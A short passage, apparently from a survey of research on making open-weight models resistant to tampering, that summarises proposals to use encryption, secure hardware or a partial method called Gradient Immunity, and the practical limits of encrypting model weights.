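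Rosati and colleagues suggest that real guarantees may have to come from encryption or secure hardware. *Gradient Immunity* takes a partial approach, protecting a small part of the model that matters for safety and leaving most weights open. Casper and colleagues see a practical obstacle to full encryption, since current methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. They also note that a model locked in this way is not open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run all of it independently.
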